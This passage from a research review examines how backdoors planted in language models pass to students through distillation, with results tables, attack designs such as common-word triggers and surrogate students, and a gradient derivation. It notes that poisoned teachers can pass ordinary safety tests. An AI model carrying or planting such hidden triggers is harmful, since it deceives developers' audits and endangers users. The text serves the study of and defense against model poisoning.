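LoRA gave the student little protection. Depending on the training settings, students trained with it had jailbreak ASRs of 11.0% to 48.2% and French ASRs of 55.1% to 80.5%. Full fine-tuning at the standard settings gave about 24% and 64% in the same tests. A student that matches the teacher's probabilities gets a little information about the backdoor from a large share of its training examples, which may be enough to learn it even when only a few of the student's weights can change.

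### When the attacker guesses the wrong dataset

An attacker has to guess which data the developer will use for distillation in order to choose trigger words that are common in it. De Muri and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically anticipate the use of public datasets. They tested wrong guesses by choosing the trigger for one dataset and distilling on another. The next table shows results for the jailbreak backdoor with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter student. Each cell gives the ASR, then the FTR in brackets. CodeAlpaca is a set of programming instructions.

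| Datasets the attacker anticipated | Student distilled on Alpaca | On ShareGPT | On CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 23.9% (1.9%) | 7.8% (2.2%) | 8.9% (2.3%) |
| Alpaca and ShareGPT | 13.8% (2.2%) | 37.7% (4.2%) | 11.8% (3.2%) |
| Alpaca, ShareGPT and CodeAlpaca | 16.9% (2.6%) | 59.9% (6.4%) | 36.9% (9.0%) |

When the attacker anticipated only Alpaca, the students distilled on the other two datasets complied with 7.8% and 8.9% of triggered requests. The paper counts this as transfer, and the trigger did make these students comply more often. But the attacker gained almost nothing in absolute terms, because a student distilled from a clean teacher on either dataset complied with 9.0% of harmful requests without any trigger.

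The comparison also shows that a poisoned teacher can look safer than a clean one, so a developer who tests both on harmful requests without the trigger may choose the poisoned one. The clean 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 10.0% of these requests and the poisoned one with 3.1%, probably because the attacker's training data included many refusals.

French answers give a clearer measure, because students of a clean teacher never answered in French. With the trigger chosen for Alpaca, ASR was 50.2% on CodeAlpaca, 13.4% on ShareGPT and 10.6% on mathematics problems. The trigger words appear far less often in the mathematics problems, which fits the explanation, although they are also rarer in ShareGPT than its low ASR would suggest.

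When the attacker anticipated more datasets, the highest jailbreak ASR rose to 59.9%, which is the paper's headline figure of about 60%. In these tests the researchers inserted every word in the attacker's pool into the prompt, so the trigger for that result had up to nine words instead of three. Some of the increase may come from the longer trigger rather than from better guessing.

Results with other models were mixed. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 63.3% of harmful requests with the trigger and 45.3% without it. A Mistral 7B student of the Llama 2 7B teacher complied with about 21% with or without the trigger. Both students were unsafe, but the Mistral student had no jailbreak backdoor in the usual sense, and the Qwen student's backdoor was far from hidden. The paper gives no results with a clean teacher for these pairs, so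 the unsafe behavior could have come from the poisoning or from distillation itself.

### Text compared with probabilities

If the explanation above is right, a student trained on the teacher's text should learn much less, because a rise from 0.005% to 0.25% hardly ever shows in the words the teacher writes. Mansurov and colleagues tested this by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only what the student learned from. They say De Muri and colleagues tested sequence distillation, but De Muri and colleagues trained their students on logits, so the comparison between text and logits is Mansurov and colleagues' own contribution.

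The researchers trained two teachers, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 4B, to refuse harmless requests when a trigger was present. They distilled each teacher into one student of the same size and one smaller student. All students trained on the same 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, with no examples of the backdoor. For logit distillation, the students matched only the teacher's 1,000 highest logits at each token. The table shows how often each student refused when the researchers added a composite trigger of common words.

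| Teacher | Student | Before distillation | Sequence distillation | Logit distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 4B | 1.5% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma 4B | Gemma 2B | 1.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average | | 0.75% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

The teachers refused 99% or more of the triggered prompts. Students trained on the teachers' text learned essentially none of this behavior, while students trained on their probabilities learned more than half of it on average. But the average depends heavily on the trigger. Mansurov and colleagues also tested three triggers, each a single rare word or number. Across all four triggers, the average was 31.0% for logit distillation on Dolly and 1.3% for sequence distillation.

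The single-item triggers still reached between 6.5% and 46.0% through logits, which is surprising because De Muri and colleagues found little transfer from triggers with only one part. The target behavior may explain the difference. A model can refuse any question, but a student distilled on harmless questions rarely has the chance to comply with a harmful one. The teachers may also have responded less precisely to their triggers. Mansurov and colleagues trained each teacher on about 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned. The backdoors in the Qwen teachers leaked into ordinary behavior, with those teachers refusing 4% to 5.5% of prompts without a trigger, compared with 0.5% for the unpoisoned model.

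Leaked refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemma teachers refused only 2% to 2.5% of clean prompts, against 1.5% before poisoning, yet their students learned the backdoor better. The researchers also found a change that refusal rates miss by measuring the probability each model assigned to the exact refusal sentence from the poisoned training data. On clean prompts, the Qwen and Gemma teachers gave its tokens average log-probabilities of −0.27 and −0.49, or typical probabilities of about 76% and 61%. The unpoisoned models gave −4.95 and −3.20, or about 0.7% and 4%, on prompts containing triggers they hadn't been trained on. Much of the difference probably comes from later words, which a poisoned teacher can easily predict once the sentence has begun. Even so, poisoning had clearly changed the teachers' probabilities on prompts without a trigger.

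The students rarely repeated the teacher's refusal sentence. Searching for its exact wording gave every student an ASR of 0%, including the one that refused 85.5% of triggered prompts. An auditor who knew the trigger but used only this search would have missed the backdoor. Mansurov and colleagues therefore used a language model to recognize refusals in any wording, and it agreed with human judgments on 98% of 50 sampled answers.

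Many of the refusals included a claim that the question made no sense, particularly with the composite trigger, whose words made the prompts ungrammatical. Some students might therefore have become more likely to reject any odd prompt. The students trained on the teacher's text almost never refused the same prompts, so the effect must depend on the logits. But the backdoor experiments did not include a student trained on a clean teacher's logits, so they can't show whether logit distillation alone makes a model more likely to reject odd prompts. Most results also come from a single training run, so the large gap between text-trained and logit-trained students is more reliable than any one percentage.

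When students learned from logits on Dolly, same-size students refused more often than smaller ones for all four triggers in both model families. With the composite trigger, same-size students refused 77% of the time on average, compared with 38% for smaller students. This difference could come from starting weights rather than size. Each same-size student started from the weights its teacher had before poisoning, while the smaller students started from different ones. A student larger than its teacher can't share those weights, so we can't infer from these experiments that it would inherit even more of the backdoor. Separating the two effects would require experiments that vary size and shared weights independently.

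### Earlier results from image classification

Researchers had already found the same problem in image classifiers, mostly while compressing large networks into small ones. In *BackWeak*, Wang and Zhao (2025) credit Ge and colleagues with the first attack designed to survive distillation, ADBA (2021). The attacker trains a surrogate student to stand in for the developer's and adjusts the trigger until it works on the surrogate. De Muri and colleagues note that ADBA assumed the attacker knew exactly which data the developer would use.

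*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) removed the need to alter the student's data. Its trigger is a statistical property of the whole image, related to contrast, that varies naturally in any collection of photographs. Some of the developer's own images therefore contain the trigger, and the poisoned teacher labels them accordingly. The paper reports an attack success rate above 98% after distillation on a trusted dataset, compared with an average of 1.4% for existing attacks. The student did see the trigger, even though nobody had tampered with its data.

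In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) studied distillation into a smaller student when developers lack the teacher's original training data, perhaps for privacy reasons, and use substitutes. They planted ten backdoors in separate copies of a small image network. Distillation on 10,000 ordinary clean images passed on none of them. Three methods that used substitute images each passed on between three and eight, with attack success rates above 90%.

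Two of those methods generate images on which teacher and student disagree, because these give the student the most to learn. Hong and colleagues explain why this search can rediscover the trigger. Let $x$ be an image and $\delta$ the trigger. A student without the backdoor ignores the trigger, so $S(x+\delta)=S(x)$, and

$$D_{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x+\delta)\big)=D_{KL}\big(T(x+\delta)\,\|\,S(x)\big)\ge D_{KL}\big(T(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big).$$

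The inequality should hold whenever the two models roughly agree on the clean image, since the trigger changes only the teacher's answer. The models then disagree most on images that contain the trigger or something like it, and the method generates these images without anyone knowing the trigger.

The third method made its training images from patches of a single unrelated photograph. Neither the attacker nor the teacher helped make them, so they contained no deliberate trigger, yet some backdoors still transferred. The poisoned teacher's probabilities apparently contain more information about the backdoor on such unfamiliar images than on ordinary ones. This is the clearest evidence from image models that a student can learn a backdoor from trigger-free data. Transfer also depends on which trigger-free data is used, since none of the ten backdoors transferred through ordinary clean images.

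### Triggers that fool clean models too

A high ASR after distillation doesn't prove that the student inherited a backdoor. Some small changes to an image make many classifiers give the same wrong answer, even if nobody has poisoned them. An attacker who optimizes a trigger until it works on a surrogate student may have found such a change, which would then work on the real student whether or not its teacher was poisoned.

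Wang and Zhao checked this by applying triggers to clean models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, their version of ADBA's trigger made clean models choose the target class for 85% to 97% of images. The next table gives results for one lightweight student, MobileNet-V2, which was trained on images without triggers and learned from the outputs of a larger ResNet-34 teacher. ImageNet-50 is a set of larger photographs in 50 classes, and BackWeak is Wang and Zhao's own attack.

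| Dataset | Attack | ASR with a clean teacher | ASR with a poisoned teacher | Accuracy on clean images (clean → poisoned teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ADBA | 95.6% | 91.6% | 90.3% → 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BackWeak | 3.7% | 97.5% | 90.3% → 89.8% |
| ImageNet-50 | ADBA | 0.8% | 62.0% | 76.3% → 52.0% |
| ImageNet-50 | BackWeak | 2.5% | 81.4% | 76.3% → 75.7% |

On CIFAR-10, ADBA's trigger worked slightly better on the student of a clean teacher than on the student of the poisoned one, so its success isn't evidence of an inherited backdoor. On ImageNet-50, the trigger worked only when the teacher was poisoned, but the attack also ruined the student's accuracy. Wang and Zhao re-implemented ADBA and restricted the strength of its trigger, so the original may behave differently. On both datasets, the trigger from their own attack had almost no effect on clean models and a large effect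 on students of the poisoned teacher, which means those students inherited a backdoor.

BackWeak also supports the argument that a perfectly hidden backdoor can't transfer. When Wang and Zhao used large training steps to plant the backdoor, the attack success rate was 100% on the teacher but only 3.6% on the student, and the teacher kept all its accuracy on clean images. With much smaller steps, the student's rate rose to 97.4% and the teacher's accuracy fell by about three points. Wang and Zhao suggest that large steps let the teacher learn the backdoor separately from its ordinary task, while small steps mix the two. Mixing them changes the teacher's answers on clean images, and the student can learn the backdoor from those changes.

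The same doubt applies to text classifiers. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* applied the surrogate-student method to language models, with teachers of 340 million to 6.7 billion parameters and smaller students trained on clean data. Its optimized triggers had ASRs of roughly 60% to nearly 100% on the students, while the ASR of ordinary triggers fell from 100% to below 20%. But the paper also reports that its triggers work when the teacher is clean. Some of them consist of words already associated with the target label, such as an enthusiastic word for "positive", so a student could learn much of the association from clean data. The method may still strengthen the effect, because its ASR rose as the student relied more on the teacher, but the reported ASRs overstate how much the student inherited.

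A NeurIPS 2025 paper introduced distillation-conditional backdoors, which stay dormant in the teacher and become active in the student. But Wang and Zhao suspect that these backdoors too rely on triggers that fool clean models.

The logit results for language models are more convincing. Mansurov and colleagues tested the triggers on each student before distillation, and no student refused more than 6% of triggered prompts. De Muri and colleagues' students probably inherited the French backdoor too, since a few common English words are unlikely to make a clean model answer in French. Their jailbreak results are less certain, because scattered extra words might weaken a model's refusals even without a backdoor, and the paper doesn't report how students of a clean teacher respond to the trigger.

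### What a large student from another family would lack

In all of the strongest language-model results so far, the teacher gave the student its next-token probabilities. A small teacher could do the same for a large student from its own family, but not easily for one from another family, because different families usually divide text into different tokens. The KL divergence compares the two models' probabilities for each outcome $c$, so both models need the same list of outcomes. If the teacher splits "unsafe" into "un" and "safe" but the student treats it as one token, the student has no matching probability for "un", and the two models' positions in the sentence no longer line up from then on.

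De Muri and colleagues chose their main teacher and student to have matching vocabularies. They also report a French ASR of 68.6% for a Mistral 7B student of a Llama 2 7B teacher, so a backdoor can transfer between model families. They don't explain how they matched the two vocabularies, so it's hard to generalize from this result. A developer without a way to match them could train the student on the teacher's text instead, which passed on almost nothing in Mansurov and colleagues' experiments.

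The vocabulary problem disappears when the teacher only chooses between a few labels. In the example of the company that screens chatbot requests, any two models can assign probabilities to "safe" and "harmful", whatever tokens they use, but those two numbers carry much less information about the teacher.

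## How do a few triggered prompts carry the backdoor across?

A backdoor with a rare trigger seldom transfers when the student's prompts never contain the trigger, but a small number of triggered prompts can transfer it. Fu and colleagues found that 0.5% of prompts was enough in on-policy distillation, where the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only probabilities, so the student never trained on a harmful answer written by someone else. These results show how the backdoor transfers, but no student was larger than its teacher, so transfer to a strong student remains untested.

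### What 48 prompts can do

The researchers fine-tuned each teacher on a mixture of triggered prompts paired with the target response, similar prompts paired with ordinary responses, and clean prompts. The trigger was an uncommon word that fitted naturally into the prompt. After fine-tuning, every teacher had an ASR of at least 85% and an FTR of at most 10%.

The students were ordinary instruction-tuned models. Each trained for 150 steps on 64 prompts per step, or 9,600 prompts in total. The prompts came without answers, and the student wrote one answer of up to 128 tokens to each. Training then reduced the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The trigger appeared in 48 prompts at 0.5% exposure, or about one every three steps, and in 192 prompts at 2%.

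Fu and colleagues tested four teacher-student pairs: a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 teacher with students of 3 billion and 1 billion parameters, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 teacher with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher with an 8-billion-parameter student. In the main experiment, the target behavior was complying with harmful requests. At 0.5% exposure, the students' ASR ranged from 31.7% to 71.7%. At 2%, it exceeded 60% in several pairs and reached 89.2% in the same-size Llama pair, where teacher and student had started from the same weights.

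The conditional gap, the difference between ASR and FTR, also widened as exposure increased, so the students were not simply becoming more compliant with every request.

Other target behaviors transferred too. At 2% exposure, a backdoor that flipped the sentiment label of film reviews had an ASR above 90% in all four pairs, with an FTR generally below 5%. A backdoor that made the student write like a pirate had an ASR of 69% to 77%.

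### How often the student needs to see the trigger

Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, found the same kind of transfer with Qwen2.5 models. They added 10 to 100 triggered prompts to 1,000 clean ones. The table shows how often the students complied with triggered harmful requests after eight passes through the data.

| Teacher → student | 10 triggered prompts | 30 | 50 | 100 |
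|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B → 3B | 2.4% | 66.1% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
| 7B → 7B | 1.4% | 49.7% | 82.7% | 74.0% |
| 3B → 1.5B | 0.7% | 0.8% | 20.1% | 98.4% |
| 7B → 3B | 0.8% | 0.5% | 7.3% | 52.3% |
| 7B → 1.5B | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 83.7% |

Students the same size as their teacher needed fewer triggered prompts to pick up the backdoor than smaller students did. But they also shared their teacher's starting weights, as in the logit experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, so size may not be the reason. With 100 triggered prompts the advantage disappeared, and two of the three smaller students had a higher attack success rate than either same-size student.

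The low figures in the first column were partly due to short training. When Luo and colleagues doubled the training to 16 passes, 10 triggered prompts raised the 3B → 3B student's ASR to about 67% and the 7B → 7B student's to 27%, although two smaller students trained for as long stayed near zero. The number of times a student sees the trigger doesn't fully predict the result. The 3B → 3B student reached 44.7% after seeing 10 triggered prompts 12 times each, but only 2.2% after seeing 30 of them 4 times each. Both add up to 120 exposures, so the total length of training must also matter. The same attack can therefore look different depending on whether it is measured by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the data.

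An ordinary safety test would have missed the backdoor. Luo and colleagues had trained their teachers to refuse harmful requests more reliably when the trigger was absent, and the students learned this too. Without the trigger, the 3B student complied with 33.0% of harmful requests before distillation and 3.5% after distillation with 30 triggered prompts, so a developer would have concluded that the training had made it much safer.

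The attack success rates may overstate the practical danger, though. Luo and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if a classifier flagged it, and both triggered answers they print are nonsense that would not help anyone commit the crime in question.

### Does it matter who writes the answers?

Fu and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with three methods that train the student on answers the teacher has already written: sequence distillation, logit distillation with the forward KL divergence, and logit distillation with the reverse KL divergence (offline reverse KL). The teacher and student were both Llama 3.2 3B, and 2% of the prompts contained the trigger.

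| Method | ASR | FTR | Conditional gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2% ± 8.8 | 15.8% ± 13.8 | 73.3 ± 11.8 points |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7% ± 10.4 | 6.7% ± 2.9 | 50.0 ± 13.2 points |
| Logit distillation | 61.7% ± 7.6 | 8.3% ± 2.9 | 53.3 ± 5.8 points |
| Offline reverse KL | 53.3% ± 2.9 | 16.7% ± 12.6 | 36.7 ± 10.4 points |

On-policy distillation transferred the backdoor most strongly, but the margins are uncertain. The rates and spreads are consistent with three runs on 40 test prompts each, which would mean that one prompt changes a run's ASR by 2.5 points. The on-policy student's FTR varied widely, so in some runs the harmful behavior probably leaked into untriggered requests. On-policy distillation had its clearest advantage over offline reverse KL, with a conditional gap 37 points larger.

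Even the on-policy advantage may have little to do with backdoors. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on reasoning tasks, without any poisoning. Forward KL worked about equally well whether the teacher or the student wrote the text. Reverse KL was much more sensitive to who wrote it and worked better on the student's own text. Offline reverse KL may therefore have transferred less of the backdoor because it is a less effective way to learn from a teacher in general. Fu and colleagues did not test forward KL on the student's own answers, which would have shown how much of the on-policy advantage comes from who writes the text.

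Sequence distillation produced an ASR of 56.7% in Fu and colleagues' experiment, whereas Mansurov and colleagues found near-zero transfer with text alone. The difference is that the prompts for Mansurov and colleagues' students never contained the trigger, while 192 of Fu and colleagues' prompts did. A teacher with an ASR of at least 85% would have answered most of the harmful requests among those 192 prompts with harmful text. The student then trained directly on those answers, much as if someone had poisoned its dataset. Without triggered prompts, the teacher writes ordinary answers that contain almost no evidence of the backdoor.

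In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a backdoor transferred only weakly when none of the training prompts contained the trigger. The student learned from number sequences its teacher had written. It showed the target behavior on at most 17.0% of triggered prompts, and only after about 3.4 million training examples. Both models were copies of the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

### How the teacher's probabilities change the student

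Fu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor transfers because a mostly safe student occasionally writes a harmful answer to a triggered prompt and the teacher reinforces it. They removed every harmful answer the student wrote before the teacher scored it, but the ASR and the conditional gap still rose with exposure, much as before. The student must therefore have been learning from the teacher's probabilities on the student's harmless answers, including refusals.

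To see how that works, take one point in an answer where the student is about to choose its next token. Let $q_C(v)$ be the teacher's probability for token $v$ when the prompt is clean and $q_T(v)$ its probability when the prompt contains the trigger, with the same partial answer in both cases. The trigger's effect on the teacher is the log ratio

$$\delta(v)=\log\frac{q_T(v)}{q_C(v)},$$

which is positive for tokens that the trigger makes more likely. Suppose the student hasn't learned the trigger yet, so it has the same probabilities $p(v)$ in both cases. With a loss weight $\lambda$, the reverse KL loss against a teacher distribution $q$ is $\lambda\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$. Subtracting the clean loss from the triggered loss cancels the $\log p(v)$ terms and leaves

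$$\Delta\ell=-\lambda\sum_v p(v)\,\delta(v).$$

The student computes its probabilities from logits $z$ with the softmax function, for which $\partial p(u)/\partial z_v=p(u)\big(\mathbf{1}[u=v]-p(v)\big)$. Differentiating $\Delta\ell$ gives

$$\frac{\partial\,\Delta\ell}{\partial z_v}=-\lambda\,p(v)\Big[\delta(v)-\sum_u p(u)\,\delta(u)\Big].$$

The sum is the trigger's average effect, weighted by the student's probabilities. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a token with an above-average trigger effect gets a higher logit on triggered prompts than it would on clean ones.

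Consider a case with only two tokens, "refuse" and "comply". The student refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The teacher's probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05 without the trigger, and 0.2 and 0.8 with it. Then

$$\delta(\text{refuse})=\log\frac{0.2}{0.95}\approx-1.56,\qquad \delta(\text{comply})=\log\frac{0.8}{0.05}\approx2.77.$$

The student's weighted average is $0.9\times(-1.56)+0.1\times2.77\approx-1.13$, so the gradient difference on "comply" is

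$$-\lambda\times0.1\times\big(2.77-(-1.13)\big)\approx-0.39\,\lambda.$$

Training raises the logit for "comply" on triggered prompts relative to clean ones. The gradient is about $+0.07\lambda$ on the clean prompt, which makes the student slightly less likely to comply, and about $-0.32\lambda$ on the triggered prompt, which makes it more likely to comply. The student can reduce both losses only by responding to the trigger, so it learns the harmful behavior and also learns to hide it when the trigger is absent.

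This calculation doesn't depend on which token the student writes. Even if the student refuses, the loss still includes the 80% probability that the teacher assigned to "comply" at that point, which is why removing the harmful answers didn't stop the transfer.

Many developers save compute by having the teacher score only the token the student wrote, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the most common implementation in earlier work. The student still learns something from a refusal, because the poisoned teacher gives it a low score when the trigger is present. But nothing directly rewards compliance until the student happens to comply. Luo and colleagues found that this slows transfer. With 10 triggered prompts, their 3B → 3B student had an ASR of 1.9% after 12 passes when the teacher scored only the written token, and 44.7% when it scored the student's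 16 most likely tokens.

### Removing and scrambling the trigger's effect

If the difference between $q_T$ and $q_C$ carries the backdoor, removing it should prevent transfer. For each triggered prompt, Fu and colleagues took a clean version with the same meaning and split the teacher's log-probabilities, $\ell_C$ and $\ell_T$, into a shared part and a difference:

$$M=\frac{\ell_C+\ell_T}{2},\qquad \Delta=\frac{\ell_C-\ell_T}{2}.$$

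The first intervention trained the student on $M$ alone, converted back into probabilities, for both versions of the prompt. The conditional gap fell to nearly zero, and the attack success rate dropped substantially.

The intervention removes the backdoor's dependence on the trigger and dilutes the harmful behavior, but some of that behavior remains in the supervision. In the two-token case, the shared part gives "comply" a probability of about 31% whether or not the trigger is present. A student that starts out complying 10% of the time would therefore become more compliant on both kinds of prompt, without learning to tell them apart.

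The near-zero gap is also not very surprising, because a student that receives the same probabilities with and without the trigger gets no training signal to treat the two prompts differently. The second intervention is more informative. The researchers kept the full size of the difference but reversed its direction in half of the pairs, so that the teacher's triggered probabilities went with the clean prompt and vice versa. The gap shrank again, and in some settings it became negative. Creating a backdoor therefore requires the teacher's probabilities to shift in a consistent direction when the trigger appears, and a large shift alone is not enough.

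Together, the two interventions give good evidence that the conditional difference causes the transfer, and the pattern held in all four pairs. The same paper proposes a defense that weakens this difference before the student trains on it. In one internal layer of the same-size Llama student, the trigger increasingly moved activations in the direction associated with the teacher's backdoor as the conditional difference grew. This fits the explanation, but it's a correlation in one pair of models that began with identical weights.

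### Why the student's own habits matter

The gradient formula contains the student's probability $p(v)$ as a factor, so a token with almost no probability under the student gets almost no gradient, however probable it is under the teacher. The forward KL gradient has no such factor. Piskorz and colleagues show that its value for a logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, so in the two-token case the trigger's effect on "comply" is always $0.05-0.8=-0.75$ times the loss weight. The next table keeps the teacher from the example above and changes only the student.

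| Student's probability of complying | Gradient difference, reverse KL | Gradient difference, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −1.08 λ | −0.75 λ |
| 10% | −0.39 λ | −0.75 λ |
| 1% | −0.043 λ | −0.75 λ |
| 0.1% | −0.0043 λ | −0.75 λ |

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, tested this prediction with a mistake instead of a backdoor. They trained teachers to end a list one item early about 20% of the time, then distilled them on-policy into smaller students that almost never made this mistake. After 42 steps, forward KL had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, and reverse KL had raised it by less than 0.05 points. When the researchers increased the reverse KL gradient to the size of the forward KL gradient at the decision whether to end the list, the mistake transferred in both pairs of models they tried.

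Fu and colleagues' students, by contrast, learned the backdoor easily through reverse KL, probably in part because they already showed the target behavior sometimes. Li and colleagues found that reverse KL did pass on the mistake to students that already made it in as few as 0.1% to 0.3% of their answers. Compliance with harmful requests is far more common than that. Before any distillation, the Qwen2.5 1.5B model, which both backdoor papers used as a student, complied with 26.0% of harmful requests in Luo and colleagues' tests. The pirate backdoor also had a lower ASR than the label backdoor in every pair, which fits this explanation because chatbots rarely talk like pirates, while sentiment classifiers often output "negative".

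Fu and colleagues also trained for more than three times as many steps as Li and colleagues, at ten times the learning rate. When Li and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight runs with one Qwen3 student learned the mistake, so a low starting probability can delay transfer without preventing it.

### What a larger student might change

Neither backdoor study included a student larger than its teacher, and Fu and colleagues list model scale among their limitations. Any prediction about a strong student is therefore an inference, mostly from experiments without backdoors.

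Small teachers can steer larger students through on-policy distillation. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained intensively on mathematics to teach an 8-billion-parameter one. Plain on-policy distillation raised the student's average score from 17.0% to 46.5%, close to the teacher's 48.8%. A student can also follow a teacher that is worse than itself. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (Feng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) started with a 7-billion-parameter student that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition and a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher that scored 51.3%. Distillation lowered the student's score to about 50%. The student's greater ability did not stop it from copying the teacher's probabilities, and nothing in the gradient formula suggests that a backdoor would be an exception.

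A larger student might learn the backdoor more slowly if it is better at refusing. A student that complies with 0.1% of harmful requests would start with about a ninetieth of the reverse KL signal of one that complies with 10%. Luo and colleagues' results fit this, since the 7B student complied less often than the 3B student before training and took longer to learn the backdoor from 10 triggered prompts. But the 7B student also had a larger teacher, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the student's initial compliance rate. The delay would disappear with forward KL, which has the same gradient as the usual loss on soft labels. A large model trained to screen requests using a small model's probabilities for "safe" and "harmful" would get the full training signal from every triggered request, however confident it was at the start.

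Developers who want to avoid dragging a strong student down have begun to transfer only what training changed in the small model. Feng and colleagues reward the student for tokens that became more likely between an earlier checkpoint of the teacher, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the final one, $\pi_T$:

$$r(v)=\log\pi_T(v)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(v).$$

This raised the 7-billion-parameter student from 56.7% to 63.1%. The method's effect on a backdoor would depend on when the attacker planted the backdoor. If both checkpoints contain it, the subtraction should cancel most of it. If only the final checkpoint contains it, and the earlier one behaves like the clean teacher in the two-token case, the reward for "comply" on a triggered prompt is $\log(0.8/0.05)\approx2.77$, which equals $\delta(\text{comply})$. The method would then keep the backdoor while removing the small model's other weaknesses.

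## Does the student copy the teacher's backdoor or learn its own?

A student that sees triggered prompts often learns its own version of the backdoor. Sumit and colleagues found students that responded to different strings than their teachers did, or to triggers in fewer positions, and some that learned the backdoor almost as well without a teacher. The attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on the exact trigger, so it can't show any of this.

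In the screening example, the large model could have the same ASR whether it had learned the planted phrase, any odd ending, or the phrase only in one position. Neither the false trigger rate (FTR) nor the conditional gap (ASR minus FTR) separates these cases, because ordinary requests have no odd endings. In the examples that Fu and colleagues print, the clean prompt has a common word where the triggered prompt has a rare one, so a student that reacted to any rare word could show as large a gap as one that had learned the exact trigger.

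### Measuring selectivity

Sumit and colleagues therefore tested every model on six control strings as well as the trigger. Let $A$ be the share of prompts with the exact trigger on which the model shows the target behavior, and $C_j$ the share with control string $j$. Selectivity is

$$S=A-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6}C_j.$$

The trigger was a rare two-letter string, the controls were other two-letter strings, and the target behavior was answering a harmless instruction with one fixed refusal sentence. A model that responds only to the exact trigger scores 1, and one that responds equally to the trigger and the controls scores 0.

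When the researchers put the trigger at random places in the prompt, their Qwen teachers refused on 96% of triggered prompts and 51% of prompts with a control string. Their students refused on 16% and 19%. This gives

$$S_{\text{teacher}}=0.96-0.51=0.45,\qquad S_{\text{student}}=0.16-0.19=-0.03.$$

The students also refused 12% of prompts with no added string, while the teachers refused 2%. The students had become somewhat more likely to refuse in general, with no special response to the trigger.

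### Same success rate, different backdoor

The experiment used three model families: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The teachers had 3 billion parameters, or 4 billion for Gemma, and the students had 1 billion, or 0.5 billion for Qwen. In each family, the researchers planted the backdoor in six teachers, three with the trigger at random word boundaries and three with it appended to the instruction. They then used each teacher to train a student on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the trigger. The training loss gave equal weight to the teacher's text and its next-token probabilities.

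The next table gives averages over three teachers and their students. The middle columns show how often each model refused, first with the trigger and then with a control string.

| Family | Trigger placement | Teacher: trigger / controls | Student: trigger / controls | Selectivity, teacher → student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 96.3% / 51.4% | 16.1% / 18.6% | 0.450 → −0.026 |
| Llama | Random | 99.5% / 38.3% | 47.4% / 28.4% | 0.612 → 0.190 |
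| Gemma | Random | 99.9% / 14.1% | 79.2% / 25.5% | 0.858 → 0.537 |
| Qwen | Appended | 99.5% / 99.0% | 95.0% / 43.7% | 0.005 → 0.513 |
| Llama | Appended | 100% / 70.6% | 96.9% / 5.8% | 0.294 → 0.910 |
| Gemma | Appended | 99.7% / 13.1% | 97.4% / 16.9% | 0.866 → 0.805 |

Randomly placed triggers lost selectivity in all nine teacher-student pairs, but for different reasons. The Qwen backdoor failed to transfer. The Gemma backdoor transferred but became broader, with refusals on the controls rising from 14% to about 26%.

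With appended triggers, the students were more selective than their teachers in all six Qwen and Llama pairs. The Qwen teachers refused after almost any appended two-letter string, while their students refused after fewer than half of the wrong ones, which is still far from precise. Qwen's ASR alone would have suggested a faithful copy, since it fell only from 99.5% to 95.0%. The Gemma teachers were already selective, so their students had little room to improve.

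These directions held when the researchers trained two more students for each Qwen and Llama teacher, but the exact values were less stable. Values for the nine students of the three appended-trigger Qwen teachers ranged from about 0.42 to 0.66.

Measured selectivity also depends on the choice of controls. In a further Qwen experiment, the trigger was an appended sentence about outside circumstances. The teachers' selectivity was 0.171 against other sentences about outside circumstances and 0.927 against sentences about how to write the answer. Both figures are valid, so two models' selectivity scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same controls. Selectivity can also depend on the trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that one trigger's backdoor spread to many similar strings while another's stayed narrow.

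### Training the same student without a teacher

All of these students saw the trigger 150 times in each pass through the data, so they could have learned the backdoor from those examples alone. Sumit and colleagues' control students, which learned from human-written answers to the clean prompts instead of from a teacher, show how much the teacher added.

| Family | Trigger placement | Selectivity without a teacher | Selectivity with the teacher |
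|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Appended | 0.013 | 0.513 |
| Llama | Appended | 0.886 | 0.910 |
| Gemma | Appended | 0.771 | 0.805 |
| Qwen | Random | −0.012 | −0.026 |
| Llama | Random | 0.030 | 0.190 |
| Gemma | Random | 0.098 | 0.537 |

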